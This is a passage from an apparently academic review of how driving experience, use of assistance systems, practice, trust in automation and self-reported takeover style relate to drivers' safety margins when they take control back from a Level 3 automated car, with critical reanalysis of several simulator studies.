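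Dai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, compared 26 novices with 25 experienced drivers and also found that experienced drivers had steadier control. The difference was in steering, with experienced drivers straying less from their lane and having lower sideways acceleration, whereas Chen and colleagues found it mainly in speed control.

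*Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors* (2023) examined near-collisions with and without a forward-collision warning. Experience had no significant overall effect on minimum TTC, but the effect of the warning depended on experience (p < 0.05). Without a warning, novices tended to have shorter minimum TTCs than experienced drivers and than novices who had been warned, but neither difference was significant in follow-up tests.

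This weak pattern is worth testing again because it could explain the null result of Chen and colleagues. Experienced drivers' best-known advantage is noticing danger earlier, but a takeover request warns every driver at the same moment. Experience can then improve only the response, and a novice can make up for clumsiness by braking.

### A takeover that almost half of drivers failed

Experience did seem to matter in a harder scenario, where the outcome measured was whether drivers crashed rather than their safety margin. In *Highly automated driving*, the 2025 study of 113 drivers, participants read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car. The takeover request sounded with 8 seconds left before a collision.

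Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane at 120 km/h. The first was visible in the mirror when the request was issued but entered the blind spot three seconds later, so drivers had about five seconds after the text stopped to notice it. They could move between the two cars, slow down and go behind both, or stop.

Of the 113 drivers, 63 avoided a collision. Of these, 41 stopped or slowed sharply before changing lanes behind the second car, and the other 22 merged between the two cars. The remaining 50 drivers crashed, usually into the first fast car. The researchers chose this scenario because drivers in an earlier study had differed in how they handled it, so the crash rate does not measure how dangerous takeovers are in general.

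Each participant also took nine tests of attention and thinking. The researchers then searched for the combination of test scores, age, years licensed and annual distance that best predicted who would crash, and kept five measures.

| Measure | What the participant did | Change in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial working memory | Repeated a sequence of squares that lit up on a grid | +56% |
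| Hand-eye coordination | Kept a mouse cursor on a moving ball | +42% |
| Annual distance | Reported kilometres driven per year | +24% |
| Ignoring distractors | Gave the direction of an arrow surrounded by others | −30% |
| Stopping a response | Held back a key press when an arrow turned red | −34% |

Each percentage is for a difference of one standard deviation. The researchers describe them as changes in the probability of success, but this type of model gives changes in the odds, which is the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The effect of distance is therefore smaller than their description suggests. From the average success rate of 56%, a 24% increase in the odds raises the probability to 61%.

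That gain of five percentage points is associated with driving an extra 17,584 km a year, three times the average Delft participant's annual mileage. An increase of one standard deviation in the Delft sample's annual mileage would raise the success rate by only about two percentage points.

The final model did not include years licensed or age. Recent practice, measured by annual distance, therefore predicted success better than years licensed, but only in combination with the test scores. When the researchers tested annual distance alone, it did not separate the successful drivers from the others.

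The researchers suggest that drivers who were good at suppressing distractions and impulses crashed more because they concentrated so well on the reading that they shut out the traffic and were slower to switch back. They did not check this with eye-tracking. Drivers who avoided a crash remembered the surrounding vehicles better afterwards (p = 0.04), which fits the idea that spatial memory helps people rebuild a picture of the road quickly.

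The model classified 80 of the 113 drivers (71%) correctly, while predicting success for everybody would have been right for 56%. But the researchers selected this model from 32,767 possible combinations of measures by comparing how well each predicted these same drivers, and the best of so many will have ranked first partly by luck. The model with all 15 measures, which did not go through that selection, classified 68 drivers (60%) correctly.

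To test whether chance could explain their result, the researchers shuffled the five chosen measures 10,000 times, and none of the shuffled datasets did as well as the real one. The test would have been more convincing if they had repeated the whole search on each shuffled dataset, because chance was most likely to influence the result during the search. For now, annual distance is a plausible but weak predictor of avoiding a crash in one difficult scenario.

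### Two groups of inexperienced drivers

In the Delft data, some drivers with low annual distances had a long minimum TTC and others had a short one. Liang and colleagues suggest that some make up for their inexperience by taking over cautiously and have a shorter minimum TTC, while others may struggle to time their reactions, take over abruptly and have a longer one.

This reverses the usual reading, in which a longer minimum TTC means a safer takeover, but it is not necessarily a mistake. The table below uses the Delft speed and time budget (100 km/h and 7 seconds). It assumes that every driver needs 1.5 seconds to change lanes once they start, and that drivers who brake do so for two seconds before changing lanes.

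| What the driver does | Starts to act (s) | Leaves the lane (s) | Minimum TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves almost as soon as the beeps sound | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Brakes hard (8 m/s²), then changes lanes | 3.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Checks the mirrors at full speed, then changes lanes | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Brakes gently (2 m/s²), then changes lanes | 3.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |

The two abrupt drivers have by far the longest margins. The first moves away from the obstacle early, perhaps without looking at the next lane. The second brakes so hard that TTC rises at once and never falls below the 4 seconds that remained when the driver reacted. The two gentler drivers use up their time looking around or slowing down.

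Minimum time-to-collision (TTC) cannot exceed the TTC at the driver's first action, so a driver with poor reaction timing would have a long minimum TTC only if they acted too soon, or acted late and then braked very hard.

A driver who swerves early can also be in danger despite a long time-to-collision with the car ahead. In the 2025 study, a driver who moved left three or four seconds after the request still had at least four seconds to the stationary car, but could be about to hit another car in the blind spot.

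So the Delft explanation is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Liang and colleagues recorded steering, braking and acceleration for every takeover, yet distance driven is not among the significant predictors of the hardest braking, the strongest acceleration or the largest steering angle. This counts only slightly against the explanation, since mileage would predict these measures poorly if low-mileage drivers included both very abrupt and very gentle people.

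A more serious difficulty comes from de Winter and colleagues, who measured caution directly, as the distance each person kept from the car ahead in manual driving. Cautious drivers slowed down more after a takeover request and had a *longer* minimum TTC (a rank correlation of 0.43 with the distance kept on a rural road). Adjusting for driving experience barely changed the correlation (0.44).

The two accounts could both be right if "cautious" means different things in them. Cautious drivers lengthen the margin if they brake, but shorten it if they keep going while waiting for a perfect gap. This explanation requires that the cautious group in Liang and colleagues' study waited without braking much, but they do not report braking separately for the two groups.

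The split also has simpler explanations. The two groups might differ in age rather than caution, since the low-mileage drivers probably included both young people and older people who rarely drive any more, and older drivers tended to have longer margins. Alternatively, the model may have used mileage to identify individual drivers. If some of them happened to have long margins and others short ones, they would also look like two groups on a plot.

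Researchers could settle much of this with the existing data by plotting each low-mileage driver's minimum TTC against their hardest braking and the time of their lane change. If Liang and colleagues are right, the low-mileage drivers with a long minimum TTC should have braked or swerved harder than the others. Until someone checks, it would be unwise to tell new drivers that a long minimum TTC is a bad sign or that a short one is a sign of care.

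### Why might frequent users of assistance systems come closer?

In the Delft study, minimum TTC was shorter for participants who used assistance systems more often. Participants reported how often, out of ten times, they had used "driver assistance functions" in the past year. The average answer was three, with a standard deviation of almost four, so many must have answered near zero and some near ten.

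The question is broad, so a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control for every motorway journey could give the same answer as one who leaves a parking sensor on. The question also doesn't measure how many years drivers have used these systems. At least one participant had not driven in the past 12 months, and that person's answer is hard to interpret.

One possible reason for the shorter margin is lost practice. Someone who leaves speed and distance to the car for most of a journey gets less practice at judging when to brake. Those kilometres still count towards distance driven, so two people with the same annual mileage may differ greatly in how much of it they drove themselves. If lost practice were the cause, frequent users should handle the pedals or the wheel differently after a request. The Delft study gives this explanation little support, because assistance-system use significantly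 predicted maximum acceleration, with low importance, but not braking or steering.

Frequent users may instead expect the car to help if the situation becomes critical, and so respond to the request but brake less firmly. Liang and colleagues similarly suggest that regular use may raise people's expectations of automation, which could explain why frequent users felt that 7 seconds was too short.

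Research on adaptive cruise control offers some support. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) exposed users and non-users to a system failure and saw harmful changes in behaviour. Drivers' reactions depended on their mental model, meaning what they believed the system could do. In *Trust and the use of adaptive cruise control*, Rajaonah, Anceaux and Vienne found that when a truck cut in ahead of drivers using adaptive cruise control, some braked before the system began to respond and others only afterwards.

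Drivers' mental models of a system can also get worse if they use it without problems. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on adaptive cruise control, reports that drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never experienced, and that this had already reduced their situation awareness by the second drive. A driver who has used the system for years without trouble may have forgotten most of the warnings in the manual.

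In these experiments, drivers had to notice for themselves when adaptive cruise control failed or reacted late. In a Level 3 takeover, a request alerts them that they need to take control, so expecting the car to handle the situation should do less harm after the request. This expectation could still affect what drivers do next, but none of these studies measured that.

The simplest explanation is that people who use such systems differ from those who do not. They may have newer cars, drive more on motorways, or trust automation more to begin with. If older participants tended to own older cars without these functions, older drivers' longer margins could account for part of the apparent harm from assistance. Including age in the Delft model would not necessarily separate the two effects.

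Other research suggests the opposite of the Delft result. In *Learning from experience* (Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren, 2014), 31 drivers, 21 of whom already used adaptive cruise control, responded to a car cutting in ahead of them in a simulator. Both groups responded more slowly with the system on than without it, but the delay was significantly smaller for the experienced users. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that people with more experience of automated driving take over faster.

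Drivers can respond faster and still have shorter margins. For example, a driver who finds the situation familiar may act half a second sooner but stay calm and hardly brake, and so come closer to the obstacle than a startled beginner who brakes hard. McDonald and colleagues report that everyday experience with automation affected how quickly drivers looked up, but did not seem to have a significant effect on how they controlled the car afterwards. The Delft result therefore has no obvious mechanism.

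The amount of use may also matter. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, fifteen people new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km. Frequent users in the Delft study would normally have passed that point long before. Further use would have taught them little about operating the system, while giving them more time to forget the limits they never encountered. Familiarity could therefore help at first but later have no benefit or even do harm.

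Asking people about their habits cannot separate these explanations. A better test would be to lend cars with adaptive cruise control to people who had never used it, randomly assign who may switch it on, and compare everyone's takeovers before and after several months. If the two groups' margins stayed the same, the Delft association would most likely be caused by differences between people who choose to use assistance and people who don't.

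### The first takeover is the slowest

Practice with takeovers has a clearer effect than any other kind of experience. McDonald and colleagues found signs of this effect in nearly every study they reviewed. Citing a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, they report that takeover time falls by an average of 1.1 seconds from the first takeover to the second. Later repetitions bring smaller and smaller improvements.

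At 100 km/h, a car covers about 31 metres in 1.1 seconds. If a driver responds 1.1 seconds sooner, only steers, and takes equally long over the manoeuvre, minimum TTC increases by the full 1.1 seconds. This increase is larger than the 0.89 seconds by which automation shortened minimum TTC in the data from Happee and colleagues.

Experiments show longer minimum TTCs and fewer crashes as drivers repeat takeovers. Drivers also brake less often and have lower peak acceleration, so they probably gain the extra margin by acting sooner and knowing in advance that they will have to change lanes, rather than by braking harder. Steering takes longer to recover. In one experiment that McDonald and colleagues describe, drivers made more small steering corrections after a takeover than in manual driving, and this difference disappeared only after ten repetitions.

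Some of this learning is specific to the experiment. By the fourth takeover, a participant knows what the beeps mean, what lies ahead and which way to go. In the Delft study, every request came within a minute and called for the same lane change. In everyday driving, the first urgent request might come after months of uneventful use, on a bend, with a lorry alongside.

Most of the Delft data come from people who had already done several takeovers, which affects how far the findings on driver traits apply to first-time users. If driving experience matters most when the situation is new, averaging over nine takeovers would hide part of its effect. The 2025 study avoided this by giving each person only one critical takeover, after training in switching the automation on and off in calm conditions.

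De Winter and colleagues point out that a single reaction time is a poor measure of an individual, because the same person's times vary so much. They therefore averaged six takeovers per driver. Repetition makes the measurement more reliable, but it also gives the driver practice. Studies that test each driver only once can compensate with a larger sample, which is why the 2025 study needed 113 people. Researchers who measure repeated takeovers could also report the first one separately, without further testing.

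### Preparing first-time users

If drivers respond about a second faster after one takeover, it makes sense to let them have their first in a simulator or an empty car park. McDonald and colleagues report that describing the takeover process to drivers beforehand also shortened their first takeover times, so drivers can get some of the benefit without a practice drive. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which short training was enough to keep novices' takeover times within safe limits.

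Most of this evidence concerns how quickly drivers respond. An earlier experiment described in *Highly automated driving* compared written materials, tutorials and practice at the wheel. Drivers who had practised regained control faster, but they did not look around in ways that would help them take over well. McDonald and colleagues similarly found that training did not seem to have a significant effect on how drivers controlled the car after the takeover. Training that only makes drivers faster could even encourage them to swerve into a lane they have not checked.

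Teaching drivers what to check might prepare them for automation better than ordinary driving experience does. The University of Nottingham (2020) reported on a simulator study, carried out with the RAC Foundation, in which two groups of experienced drivers used Level 3 automation. One group received behavioural training that included a checklist called CHAT. These drivers behaved in a more measured way and better understood what the car could and could not do. Since both groups were already experienced, ordinary driving had evidently not taught them these things.

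Driving tests may eventually have to cover the use of automated systems as well. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself in real traffic jams but had a hidden human driver. The assessors thought aloud while supervising the car and responding to takeover requests, and the researchers aim to use the results in guidelines for licensing bodies. Traffic jams are a sensible place to start because the first approved systems worked in them. But speeds in traffic jams are low, so coping well there does not give a driver practice at taking over with 7 seconds left at 120 km/h.

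## Trust in automation

Drivers who regularly use assistance systems may expect the car to help in an emergency, which is a form of trust. In the Delft model, trust was the least important of the eight traits, and drivers who trusted the automation more had a longer minimum time-to-collision (TTC). In the best-known experiment on trust and takeovers, by contrast, drivers whom the researchers had encouraged to trust the car took over later and came closer to the obstacle, and six of them hit it.

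### What trust means

Lee and See (2004) defined trust in automation as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a simulator study of Level 3 takeovers, uses this definition. Reliance is a behaviour, namely how much the person leaves to the system. Trust usually leads to reliance, but a driver who doubts the car may write an overdue email anyway, and one who trusts it completely may still watch the road out of habit.

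Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. A driver who expects a Level 3 car to keep its distance in a traffic jam has good reason to. One who expects it to carry on through roadworks it can't handle trusts it too much, which is called overtrust. One who watches the car's every move on a clear motorway probably trusts it too little. The same trust score on a questionnaire can therefore be too high for one car and too low for another.

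### Questionnaires, gaze and behaviour

The simplest questionnaires consist of a single rating, such as trust from 0% to 100%. Many researchers use a 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues, which covers suspicion as well as confidence and includes words such as "deceptive" and "underhanded". Critics object that these words imply that a machine has intentions, so a low score for suspicion may only mean that the participant doesn't think cars have motives. *From Overtrust to Distrust* used a newer scale, TOAST, with nine statements about how well the system works and how well the person understands it.

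Eye trackers measure how long drivers look at the road and at a non-driving task. Researchers also record how much of the task drivers complete, whether they override the car, and how quickly they respond to a takeover request. These are all measures of reliance, from which researchers infer trust.

Performance on a secondary task does not always reflect trust in the automation. In *From Overtrust to Distrust*, 26 young drivers touched target circles on a tablet while the car drove, and those with higher trust scores touched more correct targets per second (r = 0.43). But the researchers had told everyone to score as highly as possible, so the number of correct touches also depended on skill and effort. The reported p-value is below 0.001, although this correlation would give about 0.03 with 26 people. The analysis seems to have counted each driver's four drives as independent.

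*Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2015), a larger experiment with 80 German and Chinese drivers, found no connection between questionnaire scores and behavioural measures of trust. Takeover time is a particularly awkward measure of trust because, if researchers treat a slow response as a sign of high trust, they cannot use the same data to show that trust slows drivers down.

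### How trust could shorten or lengthen the margin

Trust could reduce minimum TTC because drivers who expect the car to handle the situation, or at least to warn them in time, look at the road less often. When the takeover request comes, they know less about the surrounding traffic and take longer to check whether the next lane is free. They therefore take their first deliberate action later, when the car is closer to the obstacle. Unless they then brake harder or change lanes faster, minimum TTC falls by about as much as their response was delayed.

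Trust could also increase minimum TTC by making the takeover request less alarming. A driver who never trusted the car may think the request means that the car has failed, grab the wheel at once, and then hesitate between braking and steering. A driver who trusts the car may assume that it has spotted the obstacle in good time, look for a gap and make one smooth lane change.

Suppose two drivers receive a takeover request at the Delft speed and time budget (100 km/h and 7 seconds), and neither brakes. The alarmed driver acts after 2 seconds but hesitates and leaves the lane only after 5.5 seconds, so the minimum TTC is 1.5 seconds. The calm driver acts after 3 seconds but leaves the lane after 5 seconds, so the minimum TTC is 2 seconds.

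However, alarmed drivers may also brake hard without hesitating. If the alarmed driver instead brakes at 8 m/s² after 2 seconds, TTC rises as soon as braking starts and the minimum is 5 seconds, much longer than the calm driver's. A calmer manoeuvre lengthens minimum TTC only if the driver also leaves the lane sooner or slows down enough.

### An experiment that raised and lowered trust

In *Introduction matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) changed the trust of 40 participants by giving them information before the drive that was designed either to promote or to lower it. According to Realtime Technologies (2019), a maker of driving simulators, the trust-promoted group heard about the benefits of automated driving but was not reminded of possible accidents or injuries.

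All participants then spent 17 minutes on a motorway in a simulated Level 3 car and encountered three situations. Taking over was optional in the first and third but necessary to avoid a collision in the second. Between situations, participants had a non-driving task, and the researchers recorded how they divided their attention between it and the road.

The trust-promoted group reported more trust than the trust-lowered group, a difference the researchers describe as medium. They also looked less at the road and instruments and more at the task. In the critical situation, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later, and their mean minimum TTC was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of the 20 drivers in the trust-promoted group hit the obstacle, compared with none of the 20 in the trust-lowered group. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

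These results fit the gaze-based explanation. If the trust-promoted drivers had only steered, and had taken as long to change lanes as the other group, they would have lost the full 1.15 seconds of TTC. They lost about four-fifths of that, so they recovered only about a fifth by braking or changing lanes faster.

The averages may also hide large differences within the trust-promoted group. If the researchers scored each crash as a minimum TTC of zero, the six crashes alone could have produced the whole difference between the groups. This would happen if the other 14 drivers and the trust-lowered group both averaged 3.1 seconds, since six zeros among 20 drivers lower an average by 30%. In that case, the extra trust might have caused a few drivers to crash while barely affecting the rest.

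Körber, Baseler and Bengler decided who received which introduction, so a driver's earlier takeovers cannot explain the result, which is a major advantage over the Delft study. But the experiment establishes only the effect of the introduction, which may have changed more than trust. A medium difference in trust is conventionally about half a standard deviation. If the introduction had worked only through reported trust, an increase of one standard deviation in trust would reduce minimum TTC by about 1.9 seconds, about twice the reduction from automation itself in the data from Happee and colleagues. More probably, the trust-lowering information also made drivers more alert to danger, whatever they thought of the car. The experiment also had no group that received neutral information, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from promoting trust and how much from lowering it.

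According to the study's abstract, the trust-promoted group's odds of overruling the automation in the two optional situations were 3.65 and 5 times as high as the other group's. This is puzzling, because people who trust a car more would normally be expected to let it drive. Feng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, surveyed 277 drivers and found that those with less trust in the car's safety had a stronger intention to take over. The comparison may be reversed in the abstract, or drivers absorbed in the task may have looked up, found an unfamiliar situation and taken over to be safe.

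### Trust as a link in a chain

In the gaze explanation, trust is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. For example, experience with automation might raise trust, which might then delay the takeover. Researchers often test such chains with a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions together, so trust can be the outcome in one and a predictor in another.

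Jin, Lu and Chen (2021), in *Modeling takeover behavior in level 3 automated driving via a structural equation model*, applied structural equation modeling to 136 simulator samples. Participants could choose whether to do a non-driving task, so their trust could affect how much they watched the road. Trust acted as a mediator and explained a major part of the variation in takeover time. Time budget, previous experience with automation and the driver's self-confidence also affected takeover time directly.

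In this model, time budget, or how early the request came, had the strongest influence on how safe and stable takeovers were. The other direct influences were traffic density, age and manual driving experience. Trust seems to have affected when drivers acted more than how well they then controlled the car, although a delay in acting can still shorten minimum TTC.

Jin and colleagues describe trust as having two dimensions, self-reported trust and monitoring strategy. Including monitoring makes a link with takeover time more likely, because people who watch the road tend to respond sooner whether or not they trust the car. The result therefore supports the idea that reliance delays takeovers, but is weaker evidence about trust as an attitude.

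### Slower but smoother takeovers

A more recent experiment found signs of both effects in the same drivers. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested 42 people who had never used advanced driver assistance. Each did 21 takeovers with 10 seconds' notice, at a motorway exit, an accident or a patch of fog. Before most requests, participants did a spoken memory, arithmetic or navigation task. After each takeover, the researchers asked them to use the scale by Jian and colleagues to rate their trust during the period before the request.

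Drivers with higher trust took longer to take over (standardised coefficient 0.137) and had better takeover quality (0.083). A driver whose trust was one standard deviation higher took 0.137 standard deviations longer. Both effects are small. If trust were unrelated to the other predictors, it would account for about 2% of the variation in takeover time and less than 1% of the variation in quality. One sentence in the paper's discussion states that trust was not linked to takeover time, but the model and the conclusions include the link.

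Multiplying the coefficients along each path in the same model gives the indirect effect. Livelier eye movements in the two minutes before the request were associated with higher trust (0.29), so their effect on takeover time through trust is 0.29 × 0.137 = 0.040. They were also associated with higher workload (0.08), which was associated with longer takeover times (0.202), and this path adds 0.08 × 0.202 = 0.016. The total indirect effect is 0.056, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

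The researchers chose the direction of each link in their structural equation model. They modelled eye movements as influencing trust, whereas Körber, Baseler and Bengler changed trust and then saw gaze change. Such a model can often fit the data about equally well with a link reversed, so a good fit doesn't show which came first.

Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers who trust the car are less stressed when they take over. Their evidence is that drivers with higher trust had lower skin conductance, which tends to rise with stress. But they measured it before the takeover request, so it shows only that trusting drivers were calmer while the car was driving.

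"Better quality" in this study meant less braking, lower acceleration and less deviation from the lane. The researchers did not analyse minimum TTC, and two of their three scenarios had no obstacle from which to measure it. A trusting driver who responds later and brakes less could score well on their measure and still have a shorter minimum TTC than an anxious driver who brakes hard. The study therefore supports the idea of a calmer manoeuvre but does not show that it leaves a larger margin.

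*From Overtrust to Distrust* found no sign that trust slows drivers' reactions. The researchers split participants by their trust after a practice drive that included one takeover, and the more and less trusting halves had similar reaction times over the next four takeovers (p = 0.743). Reaction times also changed little between the first and fourth of these takeovers (90% confidence interval from 0.21 seconds faster to 0.47 seconds slower), although trust had risen.

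An increase of nearly half a second would matter with a 7-second time budget. People normally respond faster with each takeover, so practice could also have offset a delay caused by growing trust and left their average response time unchanged. The four scenarios always came in the same order, from a broken-down vehicle to a pedestrian stepping into the road, so differences in urgency could have hidden a change too.

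### The three questions in the Delft study

Liang and colleagues measured trust with three statements, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They said how far they trusted the automated car to:

- keep enough distance from the cars around it
- detect collisions ahead that it could not handle
- alert them in time to take over.

The average trust score was 3.98, with a standard deviation of 0.88 and a range from 2 to 5. Nobody had the lowest possible score, and many participants must have been close to the top of the scale. In this group, drivers with "low" trust were often lukewarm about the car rather than strongly opposed to it. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who would refuse to take their eyes off the road.

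Participants rated their trust and other traits only after the ninth takeover. Liang and colleagues mention no crashes. As far as participants could tell, the car had detected the obstacle all nine times and warned them early enough to avoid it.

The question about being alerted in time is especially open to influence from the takeovers themselves. All participants had 7 seconds, which a driver who changed lanes comfortably would probably call "in time", but one who only just avoided the wreck might not. The longer margin would then have caused the higher trust score. Drivers who wanted more than 7 seconds tended to have lower trust, and trust was the most important trait in the model of how much drivers had worried about an accident during the takeover. Both results are consistent with stressful takeovers reducing trust, but also with distrustful people finding takeovers more stressful.

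It is unclear from the Delft data how trust could have lengthened minimum TTC. Any such effect should have come through the driver's behaviour, but trust was not a significant predictor of how quickly drivers looked back at the road, pressed the button or first acted, or of how sharply they steered, braked or accelerated. However, those models also included measures of awareness or spare capacity, which may have accounted for part of trust's effect.

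Trust was also unlikely to shorten the minimum time-to-collision in this experiment. Each automated drive lasted at most a minute, and all drivers had an on-screen task and knew that a takeover request was coming. Drivers therefore had a reason to look at the task whether or not they trusted the automation. In *Introduction matters*, by contrast, participants had 17 minutes to decide for themselves how much to watch the road.

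### Does trust come before or after a good takeover?

Several experiments show that people trust automation more after a drive that includes takeovers. In *Trust in Automation*, Gold, Körber and colleagues found this among 72 drivers aged 19 to 79, each of whom had taken over three times. Hergeth and colleagues found that takeover requests lowered trust only temporarily, and that trust ended higher than it began. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) likewise found that trust fell after takeovers and after malfunctions, then recovered once the car drove without errors.

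In *From Overtrust to Distrust*, trust rose by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale among people who started with low trust, and by 0.69 points among those who started with high trust. Part of this difference is probably statistical, because people chosen for a low first score tend to score closer to the average the next time. The increase may not last. Qu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* that trust increased over short-term use but had dropped four months later.

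These studies show that trust scores after nine takeovers differ from those before the first, but not that drivers with longer margins gain more trust than others, as they would have to if good takeovers explained the Delft link.

Researchers could use existing data to test whether trust affects takeover performance or performance affects trust. Wang and colleagues collected a trust rating after each of a driver's 21 takeovers. If trust affects performance, a driver's rating after one takeover should predict how well the next one goes. The rating should rise after an unusually good takeover if performance affects trust. Comparing each driver only with their own average would remove stable differences between drivers, such as age or general confidence. The analysis would still have to account for practice, because takeovers improve with practice while trust is rising for other reasons.

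Researchers could test more firmly whether trust affects minimum TTC by randomly giving drivers trust-promoting, neutral or trust-lowering information, measuring trust before the first request, and then comparing minimum TTC. To test whether takeovers affect trust, they could randomly assign drivers an easy or difficult first takeover and ask about trust afterwards. If minimum TTC had a standard deviation of 1 second, detecting a difference of 0.4 seconds between two groups would require about 100 drivers in each, five times as many as in *Introduction matters*.

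### Calibration or the amount of trust?

More trust did not consistently shorten or lengthen the margin across studies, possibly because the studies differed in calibration, or how well drivers' trust matched the car's capabilities. The trust-promoted drivers in *Introduction matters* had heard only about the automation's benefits, so they may have trusted the car too much. The Delft participants had seen the car give nine timely warnings, so a high trust score was reasonable. In *From Overtrust to Distrust*, drivers had also practised a takeover before the researchers measured their trust, and those who trusted the car more were not detectably slower to respond.

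This explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, because none of these studies compared drivers' trust with an independent measure of what the car could do. A researcher can therefore label trust "overtrust" or "calibrated" depending on whether the driver crashed, and no result could count against the theory.

*Introduction matters* also poses a problem for the explanation that drivers trusted the car too much. The car did ask them to take over, so those who trusted it to warn them were right. If they made a mistake, it was thinking that they could look away and still respond in time. They would then have misjudged their own abilities and the time available, which a questionnaire about the car's reliability would not detect. Level 3 cars encourage this misjudgement by letting drivers look away.

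A proper test would vary trust and the car's capability separately. Half the participants would drive a car that always gave 10 seconds' warning, and half a car that sometimes gave only 5. Within each half, some would be told to expect plenty of time and others to expect little. If calibration matters most, telling drivers to expect plenty of time should shorten minimum TTC much more in the car that sometimes warns late. If the amount of trust matters most, the effect should be similar in both cars.

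## Takeover style

Drivers who trust a car equally may still take over from it very differently, for example by swerving at once or waiting for a gap. The Delft researchers tried to measure such differences with a questionnaire on takeover style. Drivers with a less anxious style had a longer minimum time-to-collision (TTC), and so, more surprisingly, did drivers with a more reckless or angry style. Patience was not a significant predictor. But participants described their style only after the takeovers, and several of the questions were about what happened in them, so the scores may reflect how the takeovers went more than what the drivers are like.

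### From driving style to takeover style

*The Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory* defines driving style as how a driver chooses to drive or habitually drives. This differs from driving skill, which is what the driver is able to do. For example, someone who tailgates may be capable of keeping a safe distance.

Taubman-Ben-Ari, Mikulincer and Gillath introduced the inventory, a questionnaire, in *The multidimensional driving style inventory* (2004). Their analysis of drivers' answers produced eight styles: dissociative (absent-minded), anxious, risky, angry, high-velocity, distress reduction (trying to relax at the wheel), patient and careful. Researchers now usually work with four broader styles, which Taubman-Ben-Ari and Skvirsky re-evaluated on two large data sets in *The multidimensional driving style inventory a decade later*.

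Liang and colleagues kept four styles but rewrote the statements to describe takeovers. Each style has five statements, which participants rated on the same five-point scale as the trust statements. The table lists paraphrases of some of these statements and plausible ways each style could change minimum TTC.

| Style | What participants rated | Could shorten minimum TTC | Could lengthen minimum TTC |
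|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Misjudged the speed of passing cars; forgot to indicate; nearly crashed after misjudging a distance; tried to reach the left lane as soon as possible | Misjudging a gap and having to wait for another | Changing lanes early without checking |
| Anxious | Felt nervous; worried about taking over after the n-back test; stayed at or below the speed limit; took deep breaths to relax | Hesitating, or feeling too overloaded to choose a manoeuvre | Braking hard straight away |
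| Angry | Swore at the automation; wanted to sound the horn; enjoyed taking risks; took chances when merging | Speeding up in the blocked lane to get ahead of another car | Forcing a way into the next lane early |
| Patient | Waited for a proper gap; preferred to be safe than sorry; took over cautiously; did not have to slam on the brake | Waiting for a gap at full speed | Braking while waiting |

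Every takeover style could plausibly lead to a longer or a shorter minimum TTC. Patience is the clearest example. Suppose two drivers at the Delft speed and time budget respond after 2 seconds, wait 2 seconds for a car to pass, and then need 1.5 seconds to change lanes. Both would agree that they had waited for a proper gap, but the minimum TTC is 1.5 seconds for the first driver, who stays at 100 km/h, and 3.1 seconds for the second, who brakes at 4 m/s² while waiting.

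This ambiguity may be why patience did not predict minimum TTC. The scoring is also a problem, because drivers who slammed on the brake were rated less patient, even though hard braking lengthens the margin. Patience scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points against 0.73 for recklessness, and a third of the takeovers had no other traffic, so drivers had no gap to wait for. The result is therefore weak evidence that patience makes no difference.

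### Anxious, reckless and angry drivers in the Delft data

If anxious drivers came closer to the wreck because they hesitated, anxious style should also predict takeover time. It was not a significant predictor in the Delft model, although perceived spare capacity may already have accounted for part of its effect, as it may have for trust. Anxious style was the only trait that significantly predicted the largest steering angle, but it was the least important of the significant predictors. Late, sharp swerves by overloaded drivers would produce such a link, but Liang and colleagues do not report whether it was positive or negative.

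Reckless drivers in the Delft study had longer margins, which is harder to explain. Younger drivers in that study tended to have shorter margins. In *Driving styles and their associations with personality and motivation*, Taubman-Ben-Ari and Yehiel surveyed 320 drivers and found that younger drivers described themselves as reckless or angry more often than older ones. If recklessness followed age in the same way in the Delft study, reckless drivers should have had shorter margins too.

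The questions may explain the link between higher recklessness scores and longer minimum TTC. A driver who moves left as soon as the beeps sound will agree with the statement about reaching the left lane quickly, and may also report nearly hitting another car. Both answers raise the recklessness score. The early lane change also lengthens minimum TTC, which is measured only to the wreck ahead. A dangerous swerve would therefore produce both a high recklessness score and a long minimum TTC. Some of these drivers may not be reckless by nature, since the researchers had told everyone to take control immediately.

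Drivers who were more reckless also tended to feel that 7 seconds was too short. This would make more sense if they had just misjudged a gap than if they enjoyed narrow margins and had room to spare.

Angry style is a significant predictor in seven of the ten Delft models, including those for pressing the takeover button, looking back at the road and braking. Reckless and anxious style are significant in three each, and patient style in one. Angry style may therefore reflect something general about how people respond to a request, but it is unclear from the questions what that is. One of the five statements is about taking a hand off the wheel in manual driving, which a relaxed driver might do as readily as an angry one.

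### Scores that may record the outcome

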